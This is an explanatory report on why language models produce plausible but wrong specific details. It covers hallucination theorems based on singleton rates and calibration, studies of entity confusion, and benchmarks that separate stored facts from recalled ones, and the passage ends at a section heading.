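# Why language models get specific facts wrong in plausible answers

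## What a plausible wrong detail is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. Their answers to factual questions usually read well and are often broadly right, but some contain a wrong date, name, number, quotation or citation that anyone could check. Researchers class such errors as *hallucination*, which means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact without signalling doubt. Some philosophers prefer the term "bullshit".

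*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives several clear examples about its first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to respond only if it knew, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Three chatbots also gave wrong titles for his doctoral dissertation. OpenAI's ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. Kalai wrote "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, so ChatGPT had the right university and field and missed the year by one. OpenAI's post announcing the paper, *Why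 language models hallucinate* (2025), describes a single chatbot giving three different titles, all wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for and reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit the letters, and said it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. PGGB has at least two real expansions: the Production Guild of Great Britain, and the PanGenome Graph Builder, software for comparing many genomes at once that was introduced in *Building pangenome graphs* (2023).

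### How a model comes to give an answer

A model handles text as *tokens*, chunks that may be whole words or pieces of words. The name DEEPSEEK, for instance, can split into D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

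P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. A birth year comes out of the same operation as a comma.

The model learns these probabilities in *pretraining*. Developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to raise the probability it gives to each token that came next. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. OpenAI points out that statements in this text aren't labeled true or false. *Post-training* then uses examples, ratings and rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in a post on its "persona selection model" that the assistant's replies are still completions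 of the "Assistant" turns in a dialogue.

The information held in a model's weights is its *parametric knowledge*. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, contrast models that rely on it alone with models that can consult a search engine or another tool. The dissertation answers came from parametric knowledge, since none of the three chatbots searched the web. A model may fail to produce a fact on request even when its weights hold that fact.

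A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer or say "I don't know", which is called *abstention*. Asking for more context can serve the same purpose. For PGGB, the model could sensibly have asked which field the user had in mind. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would do this. They removed the subject from each of 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of these prompts and answered the rest.

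*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.6 in each answer. If 60 answers are right, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone find the 40 wrong ones. Yona and colleagues use this case to distinguish calibration from *discrimination*, which is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration can also change between training stages. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing that OpenAI's older model GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards.

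### Three marks of a detail

A detail, in the sense that matters here, is specific, cheap to check, and not determined by the text around it.

Specificity is the easiest feature of a plausible wrong detail to recognise. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) list dates, names, numbers and assertions about entities as examples of specific factual claims. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note that in the phrase "born in 2002" only the last token, "02", may be wrong. Under the rule that Valjakka and colleagues apply, an answer that gets the main question right but adds a false date still counts as a hallucination.

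A detail is easy to check if a search or a glance at a record will usually settle the matter, without the need to weigh an argument. Obeso and colleagues relied on this when they had a Claude model with web search label the people, places, dates and citations in long answers, one at a time. The labels were not fully reliable. A human checker agreed with them on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items they had left alone. How easy a detail is to check also depends on who is checking. A stranger may find no public record of Kalai's birthday, which Kalai can verify instantly.

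These errors are hard to spot mainly because context can determine what kind of detail belongs in a sentence without determining the detail itself. Kalai and colleagues use the sentence "She lost it and was completely out of…" to show the failings of very simple language models. In that sentence, the word "She" is enough to determine that the ending is "her mind" rather than "his mind". In "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…", however, the context makes it nearly certain that a date follows but doesn't indicate which one, and the 364 wrong dates fit the sentence as well as the right one.

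A detail can be a descriptive phrase as well as a name or number. In one legal text that Obeso's group annotated, the model had invented a location for an event, "at his residence in San Diego". This phrase counts as a detail because it is specific, a reader could check it against the case file, and nothing else in the passage implies it.

### True to the world and true to the source

The sentence "Kalai completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2001" is true. A model might write it when summarising a biographical note that mentions the doctorate and the university but no year. The sentence would then have *factuality*, which is agreement with the world, but lack *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the source text the model was given. If the note misprinted the year as 2002, a summary that repeated 2002 would be faithful but false.

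A single error can fail both tests. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. The summary contradicts its source and is also false. The tests give different results when the source omits the fact or gets it wrong. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) notes that models are most prone to unfaithfulness when the source conflicts with their parametric knowledge.

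Valjakka and colleagues put the difference formally. Let R be the reference answer and split a model's answer into claims. A faithfulness rule flags the answer if R fails to support even one claim. A factual-correctness rule flags it only if R contradicts a claim, or if some specific claim is false. Both rules pass a bare correct answer, and both flag a wrong one or a correct one with a false detail attached. They disagree about a correct answer with a true addition that the reference lacks. (The factual rule still trusts the reference, so a mistake in R would condemn a true answer.)

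The choice affects published error rates, because many benchmarks use a language model as the grader. Valjakka's group compared such graders with human labels on 900 answers. For most pairings of grader and answering model, telling the grader to check factual correctness instead of faithfulness brought its grades closer to the human labels and reduced its bias towards false alarms. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses "faithfulness" more broadly than this report does, and counts misreading the user's question as a failure of faithfulness.

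### Vague, outdated and badly reasoned answers

A vague answer gives up precision to stay true. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date; for Kalai's birthday, the second would have been correct. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) describe a hypothetical model whose repeated answers about Albert Einstein's birth disagree on the day and month but agree on 1879. Their scoring gives 1 for the correct full date, 0 for no answer and −1 for anything false. A correct but less precise answer gets a fraction of a point that depends on how far it narrows a thousand-year window. For the year alone, the score is log(1,000) / log(365,000), or about 0.54. "10 March 1879" gets −1 because Einstein was born on the 14th.

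"Probably 10 March 1879" is harder to classify. The day is a wrong detail with or without "probably". But the answer expresses doubt, so it is not a hallucination, and *HalluScore* likewise classes a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as only an error. The hedge is still a poor one. As Ellinger and Groh observe, "probably" leaves open whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt, and a reader could reasonably distrust the part that is correct.

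An outdated answer was once true, like the name of a minister who has since left office. Adding a date corrects it ("as of 2024, the minister was…"), but no date would correct the dissertations invented for Kalai. A published figure that its authors later replaced is harder to classify. Sadi and colleagues released early results, then found that their raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so they recoded 247 replies and issued new figures. A model trained on the early release might repeat the old figures, and would be reproducing its training text correctly. But those figures were wrong when they were published, and the behaviour they described did not change between the two releases, so they are wrong details about the five models, not outdated ones.

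In a reasoning error, the model has the information it needs but works out the wrong answer. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, according to Kalai and colleagues. The question contained the word, so the number lacks the third mark of a detail. They attribute the mistake partly to the model processing text as tokens rather than individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues still classify the mistake as a hallucination, while Yona and colleagues treat reasoning errors as a separate problem.

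Sometimes a reader can't tell from the answer alone which kind of error a model made. Einstein was born in 1879 and was 26 at the end of 1905. A model that answers only "27" may have started from the right birth year and subtracted incorrectly, or started from 1878 and subtracted correctly.

### What "plausible" means

Writers on the subject use "plausible" in at least three senses. Kalai and colleagues use it in their mathematics to mean little more than fluent, so any string that is not gibberish counts as plausible. Current models rarely produce gibberish. A stricter sense is that the answer is of the right type, such as a date where a date belongs or a title that would suit a thesis in the right field. All three invented dissertations are plausible in this sense. Claude's expansion of PGGB is only partly so, because an investment fund is the kind of thing that has an acronym, but not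 this acronym. The third sense is that the answer sounds confident. This is close to Yona and colleagues' proposal to define hallucination as confident error, which would exclude a false statement with a suitable hedge.

From here on, "plausible" on its own means of the right type. This sense applies both when training produces false birthdays and when a wrong figure goes unnoticed in a summary. "Fluent" and "confident" remain separate terms for how an answer sounds, because questions about how models judge their answers, and what readers can infer from them, depend on both the sound of an answer and the detail it gives.

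Plausible answers are usually stated confidently, though they need not be. In tests by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of wrong answers were classed as unhedged. The models hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but this difference does little to help identify errors. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one has the more doubtful wording only 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this may be because the researchers told the models to be concise and kept their reasoning to a minimum. They also classed answers containing "likely" or "generally" as unhedged, so the share of errors with no qualification at all may be lower than 75.3%. Emphatic wording such as "definitely" appeared in only 2.1% of wrong answers.

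## Why rare, arbitrary facts produce errors

Chatbots seldom misspell a common word, but they often get an obscure birthday wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the training text contains a pattern that a model can learn. Spelling has one, because every appearance of a word is another example of how to write it. Birthdays share a format, a month and a number from 1 to 31, but nothing in a person's name or career indicates the day. A model can therefore learn the format from other people's birthdays, but it can learn a particular person's birthday only from text about that person.

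When an arbitrary fact is missing from the training text, pretraining can teach a model the form of the fact but not the fact itself. If the text never mentions a person's birthday and all 365 dates are equally likely, a model that assigns each date a probability of 1/365 incurs a penalty of ln 365, or about 5.9, on new text that gives the date. If it put half its probability on one date and spread the rest evenly, its average penalty would be about 6.6. Putting probability on words that aren't dates would also raise the penalty. The best predictor therefore puts all its probability on dates and divides it equally among them. Repeated sampling from those probabilities will usually give different dates, like the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai.

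### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues formalize the contrast in a theorem that links the errors a model makes when writing statements to the errors it would make when sorting statements into true and false. They call the sorting task "Is-It-Valid" (IIV). Learning theory already explains much about why classifiers fail at such tasks, and the theorem lets us apply those explanations to generated text.

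The set-up starts with a finite set of plausible statements, which divides into valid statements, V, and errors, E. The training text is a sample from a larger source that contains only valid statements, with a probability distribution p. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂. Half the items in the IIV test come from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. To use the language model as a classifier, accept a statement if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. Then, for any language model,

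err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term on the left, err, is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the probability that the classifier gets a test item wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small for most details because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the source. It is a weak measure of miscalibration that compares the model's output with the makeup of the source, rather than stated confidence with accuracy.

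The factor of 2 comes from how the test splits its weight. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the classifier accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. A wrongly accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Now suppose wrongly rejected truths make up 30% of the source. If δ is 0, statements that the classifier rejects also make up 30% of the model's output. Nearly all of that 30% must be errors, because there are only |V| true statements and the model generates each rejected one with a probability of at most 1/|E|.

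For the unseen birthday, V contains one statement and E contains 364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Because the classifier accepts no dates, both totals in δ are 0, and so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 1 − 1/364, or about 99.725%, just below the actual error rate of 364/365, or about 99.726%.

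No other classifier would do better on average. Kalai and colleagues point out in their supplement that the result of training can't depend on a birthday missing from the training text, so the true date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. If a classifier accepts k of the 365 dates, it rejects the true date with probability (365 − k)/365, and on average it accepts a fraction k/365 of the false ones. Each kind of mistake carries half the weight, so the total error rate is 1/2 for any k.

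The bound is much weaker for a model that doesn't imitate the source. A model that always answers "3 July" for a person born in autumn is wrong every time. But it puts all its probability on a statement that the source never contains, so δ is 1 and the bound is 0. A low bound is therefore no evidence of a low error rate. If "I don't know" also counts as valid, a model that always gives this answer makes no errors, and δ is again 1 if the source always gives a date. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

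### Counting the facts that appear once

Real training text includes some people's birthdays and omits others. Finding an overall error rate for birthdays requires knowing how often a question will be about someone whose birthday is missing. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the birthdays that appear exactly once. They use Good–Turing estimation, a method that originated with Alan Turing and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

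A collection of ten statements about birthdays might include four about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three other people. A statement picked at random from the ten has a 30% chance of being about someone the other nine don't mention. An eleventh statement would be in nearly the same position, so the chance that it is about someone new, which statisticians call the *missing mass*, is an estimated 30%.

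On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/N, where N is the number of statements. With only ten statements, though, it could easily be far off by chance. The guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use becomes informative for large samples. With a million statements, the estimate has at least a 99% chance of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass.

A *singleton* is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. In the example it is 30%, although the three people mentioned once make up 60% of the five people. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%

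err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 above it is the number of valid answers, the true date and "I don't know". The third term corrects for chance in the sample, and it's large unless N is very large. It's about 2.4 for a thousand training examples, 0.12 for a million and 0.005 for a billion. With only a thousand examples, the theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of 0, the guaranteed error rate on birthdays is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues leave out these corrections when they summarize the result as meaning that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays in such a case. Models rarely get country capitals wrong. Capitals appear over and over, so their singleton rate is close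 to 0 and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them.

Kalai and colleagues describe a learning procedure that memorises every birthday in its training text, including the singletons, yet has an error rate very close to the bound. All its errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The bound uses singletons only to estimate how many such people there are. When asked about one of them, the procedure abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. This helps explain why adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. A model can copy how often other writers abstain without abstaining on the facts it lacks.

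Researchers had linked rarity to error before anyone proved a theorem about it. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions less accurately when fewer pretraining documents were relevant to them, and Alex Mallen and colleagues found that models were also less accurate on less popular subjects. The models they tested are now several generations old, and later work suggests that newer models often store rare facts but fail to recall them.

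Testing the singleton theorem directly requires control over how often each fact appears. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, got this control by using records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, on 10,000 records at a time. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. At a singleton rate of 100%, perfectly calibrated models would have produced false records nearly 100% of the time. These models could produce them half as often because their miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate.

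Miao and Kearns then made calibration worse on purpose. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tried. They also fine-tuned larger language models on biographical text and again found more hallucination at higher singleton rates. This is good support for the direction of the relationship, but not for any fixed exchange rate between singletons and errors. Miao and Kearns report that the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model and the data. (Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem, reviewed the paper for publication.)

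### What the theorem takes for granted

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no mistakes. Real text contains many, and they expect these to raise the error rate. The assumption therefore makes it harder to show that models will produce errors, and it lets them show that cleaning the data wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

The calibration assumption needs more defence. Multiply the model's probabilities for all the statements it accepts by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. If L is the average training penalty, then

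δ = |dL/ds| at s = 1

If the accepted statements make up 70% of the model's output but only 60% of the source, δ is 0.1. Training can then still easily reduce the penalty by slightly lowering the probabilities of those statements. A model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment should therefore end pretraining with a small δ. Even a model that has learned nothing can meet this condition, since giving every statement the same probability makes δ 0.

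None of this automatically applies to a finished chatbot. Post-training can undo calibration, as it did to some extent for GPT-4, and it has to if the model is to abstain whenever it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated because they shouldn't hallucinate. So the theorem explains why a pretrained model makes these errors, but not why they persist after later training, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to tests that reward guessing.

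The singleton theorem also requires each answer to be drawn uniformly at random, independently of all the others, with only one way to write it. Few details are that arbitrary, though the day and month of a birth come close. A Finnish surname makes a birthplace in Finland more likely, and most people who write a dissertation do so within a few decades of their birth. A model that picks up such clues can beat chance, so for many details the guaranteed error rate should be lower than the singleton rate. The theorem also assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text, so people who ask mainly about obscure subjects could see more errors than it predicts.

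The singleton rate can't explain errors in citations, one of the best-known kinds of wrong detail. Authors publicise their work, so an article's title tends to appear on a personal page, in a curriculum vitae, on a publication server and in other people's reference lists. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, but references to books and articles have been a prominent source of hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate.

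Another suggested cause of citation errors is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Learning theory classes this as an error due to a poor model rather than missing data. A simple example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. In the sentence that begins "She lost it", the word "She" is too far back for the model to use when it predicts the ending. If "he" and "she" are equally common, the model must get at least half of the endings wrong, however much text it has seen. Modern models can use far more context. Whether they have a comparable weakness in storing titles depends on how they hold facts, which the counting argument can't settle.

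### Hallucination without calibration

The model that always answered "3 July" was wrong every time, even though the bound fell to 0. This suggests that something other than calibration makes errors unavoidable. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked for the weakest condition that does so.

In 2024, Kalai and Vempala introduced a framework that doesn't include questions or treat abstention specially. A "world" is a probability distribution over statements. Any statement with a positive probability is a fact, and every other statement is a hallucination. A model trains on a sample from one unknown world. Kalai and Vempala's two main assumptions were that at most K statements are true out of a vastly larger number, and that, once the training text is fixed, all the statements missing from it are equally likely to be true. They proved that a calibrated model must then hallucinate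 at a rate close to the missing mass, which is the total probability of the facts that don't appear in the training text.

Das and Srivastava replace calibration with a property they call *innovation*. A model innovates if it gives nonzero probability to a statement that its training text doesn't contain. Every model that hallucinates also innovates, because the training text contains only facts. Conversely, a model that innovates hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, where U is the set of unseen statements and at most K of them are true. This is because all the statements in U are equally likely to be among the true ones, so the chance that any given one the model might produce is true is at most K/|U|.

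Suppose a world's only facts are the birthdays of 1,000 people, and a model has seen none of them. K is 1,000 and there are 365,000 possible statements, so any birthday the model produces is false with a probability of 364/365, whether it spreads its guesses evenly or always gives the same date. Das and Srivastava also bound the share of the model's unseen output that is false. Here, that share is at least 97% with a probability of at least 90%. For a guarantee that holds with a probability of 364/365, the lower bound drops to only 1/1,001.

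Under the two assumptions above, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training text grows, which left open the possibility that enough data might eliminate hallucination. They could rule this out only by adding a further assumption. The innovation bounds rule it out without that assumption, because they don't depend on the size of the training text. More data can still help, since a model that has seen more facts has to guess less often. But the model can avoid hallucination entirely only if it never produces anything outside its training text.

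This last conclusion is much less plausible for real models than within the framework. The framework doesn't account for what statements mean, so it would count a correct paraphrase of a known fact as a hallucination if the source never used those words. It also rules out inference by assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model trained on "Turku is west of Helsinki" should assign a higher probability to "Helsinki is east of Turku" than to "Helsinki is west of Turku", even if it has seen neither. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, since one unseen date doesn't help predict another. Das and Srivastava's result is best read as a claim about arbitrary details, not about everything new that a model writes.

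Das and Srivastava tested whether the relationship held when their assumptions failed. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words, on 2,350 short customer reviews. They had human labellers and four language models decide whether each new text could be a review. The share of rejected texts closely followed the share of texts that were new. However, a text can pass as a review and still be false, so the test measured something closer to fluency than to factual accuracy. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

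### Why the wrong answer has the right type

According to these theories, a model that doesn't know a date gives another date, because the form of a date is easier to learn than the particular value. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what models substitute. The paper's dataset, also called FactNet, contains 1.7 billion statements from the database Wikidata, many of them linked to supporting passages in Wikipedia. The researchers turned 2,000 of its facts into questions and put them to two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B, without letting them look anything up. They then sorted the wrong answers by type.

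| Type of error | Share of wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity confusion | 34% | A related person or thing with a similar name |
| Date substitution | 28% | The date of someone's death given as the date of birth |
| Value distortion | 24% | A wrong number with the correct unit |
| Other | 14% | Includes invented values with no clear source of confusion |

The three main types of error preserve the form of the right answer, replacing a name with another name, a date with another date, or a number of metres with another number of metres. But the examples don't look like uniform random draws. A model that wrongly gives a person's date of death has evidently learned something about that person, because the date is one of thousands of possible wrong answers. The idealised learner in the singleton theorem has either learned a person's birthday or learned nothing about it. In many of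 the errors that Shen and colleagues found, the model seems instead to have learned information close to the fact but attached it to the wrong question.

GPT-4o's error rates on English questions also only partly fit the counting argument. It gave wrong answers to 34.2% of questions about dates and periods, 31.7% of those about relations between people or organisations, and 12.8% of those about locations. Locations are probably easier to infer from other facts, such as a name or a language. But GPT-4o got only 16.5% of questions about measurements wrong, even though a mountain's height is about as arbitrary as a birthday. Differences in how often the facts appear in training text might explain this, but the error rates alone are not enough to confirm it.

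Even Miao and Kearns's bigram models would produce errors that look like confusion between entities. Such a model can only put one item after another if the two appeared together in its training data, so every neighbouring pair in a false film record comes from a genuine record. For example, a false record might start with an actor and one of their real co-stars, then continue with a film that the co-star made with somebody else. Modern models use far more context, but a familiar association can still override the rest of the question.

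In July 2026, Hu, Tong and colleagues tested for this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that broadly fitted both people, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. Their example asks whether a physicist who made major contributions but did *not* formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The phrase "special relativity" is associated with Einstein, although the sentence excludes him. They argue that a model can choose the wrong person when the misleading association is much more common in pretraining text than the correct one.

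The researchers put 2,925 such questions to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each at two levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, where random guessing would give 50%. Gemini had the lowest rates, but it had also helped to write the questions. When the researchers supplied both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%, so the models could evidently compare two people when given the facts.

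Missing facts account for only part of the difference. For each question, the researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each of the two scientists. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its lower reasoning level, answered both checks correctly for 61% of the questions it got wrong. Across all eight configurations, this figure ranged from 36% to 80%. The model failed both checks for at most 5.5% of the errors in any configuration. The counting argument covers facts missing from a model's training data, so these errors mostly require another explanation.

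Hu and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their mathematics gives it little independent support. In the main theorem, they assume that the wording of the question doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates. This assumption almost directly implies that the association more common in pretraining wins. They relax it in an appendix, where strong enough evidence in the question can reverse the result. They also couldn't check whether the misleading associations were more common, because they had no access to the models' training data.

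They ruled out one simple version of the idea, that models just prefer the more famous name. They measured fame by the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, and all eight configurations made *fewer* errors on those questions than on the rest. For GPT-5.2 at its higher reasoning level, the error rates were 8.2% and 13.5%. Errors were also less common when at least one of the two scientists was in the top 1% for fame, which agrees with the 2023 finding that models do better on popular subjects. If a familiar association does lead models astray, it's more likely to be a specific one, such as a link between a person and a prize or a university, than fame in general.

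## Facts a model has stored but fails to recall

In Hu and colleagues' test, models often confused two scientists even though they could give the fact that distinguished each one when asked about it separately. The models had the information in their weights but did not recall it when answering the question that confused them.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to answer Oasis may never have stored the fact. Or it may have learned the fact from sentences that name the band before the club, so that it can recall where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these cases, but more training text or a larger model would mainly help with a missing fact, and might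 do little for one that is stored but not recalled.

*Encoding* means that a fact is stored in the model's weights. A model shows this by completing the fact in a context like the one where the fact appeared in training. *Recall* means producing the stored fact in answer to a question, however the question is phrased.

### How WikiProfile separates the two

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in their training text. Each fact links two things in the order the article mentions them. For example, one fact is that the Scottish band Love and Money was formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson.

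Each fact comes with ten questions. Two test encoding. In one, the model gets the article's text up to just before Paterson's name and must continue it. The other uses the same lead-in but ends by asking for the bassist's name. Four more test recall without the article's text. Two of these ask directly for the bassist, and two are reversed and ask for the band. Each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in conversational language. The last four repeat the recall questions in multiple-choice form.

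The researchers put the questions to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without *thinking*, which is text that a model generates before its final answer. They collected eight answers to each question, more than four million in all, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Abstentions and answers that are right but too vague don't count. A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions when it answers without thinking. It *knows* the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four recall questions. Together, the tests sort facts into five profiles.

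| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

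Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Among the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't know directly, compared with fewer than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, since a model needs to pass only one of two questions to encode a fact but all four to know it. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. Real results on the same fact are unlikely to be fully independent, but requiring more passes still lowers the share of facts counted as known. Of the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it knew 83% when asked directly and 74% when asked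 in reverse, but only 65% in both directions, so someone who asks only direct questions would see about half as many recall failures as the combined figure suggests.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger improves what it stores more than what it can recall. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall failures rose because the largest model had encoded many more facts that it could then fail to recall. It was still much better at recall than the smallest model. Without thinking, it recalled about 47% of the facts it had encoded, compared with about 6% for the smallest.

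### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails more often for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a rough measure of rarity, comparing facts from the least-viewed 20% of pages with facts from the most-viewed 20%. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, so the model recalled rare facts with thinking about as well as popular facts without it.

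Reversed questions were also harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is an example of the *reversal curse*, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2024. A model trained on "A is B" may fail when given B and asked for A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes this partly to the direction of training. Training on a sentence that runs from A to B teaches the model to predict B from text containing A, but doesn't directly teach it to predict A from text containing B.

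In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But a model can also answer multiple-choice questions by elimination. For example, the question about the band that Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again included Friends Again among its four options.

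*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model uses one stored fact to answer in both directions. The researchers trained models on invented facts, showing most of them in both directions but holding back the reverse of some. With ordinary next-token training, the models answered almost none of the held-back reversals. Two methods that hide words and train the model to restore them scored higher, from 17% to 100% across three of the datasets. When the researchers never hid the item named first, those scores fell to zero. Even in the successful models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had stored them separately.

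If chatbots store facts in the same way, a model could encode the sentence about Oasis and the Boardwalk without storing its reverse, and "failed recall" would be the wrong description. This affects many of the errors, because failures on reversed questions alone account for 40–50% of the facts that the larger models in WikiProfile don't know. However, Coda-Forno and colleagues used small models and facts seen in only one direction, whereas facts in Wikipedia often appear elsewhere in other wordings. Thinking cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2, but this fits either account, because a model that thinks can propose a band and then check where it first played.

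### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

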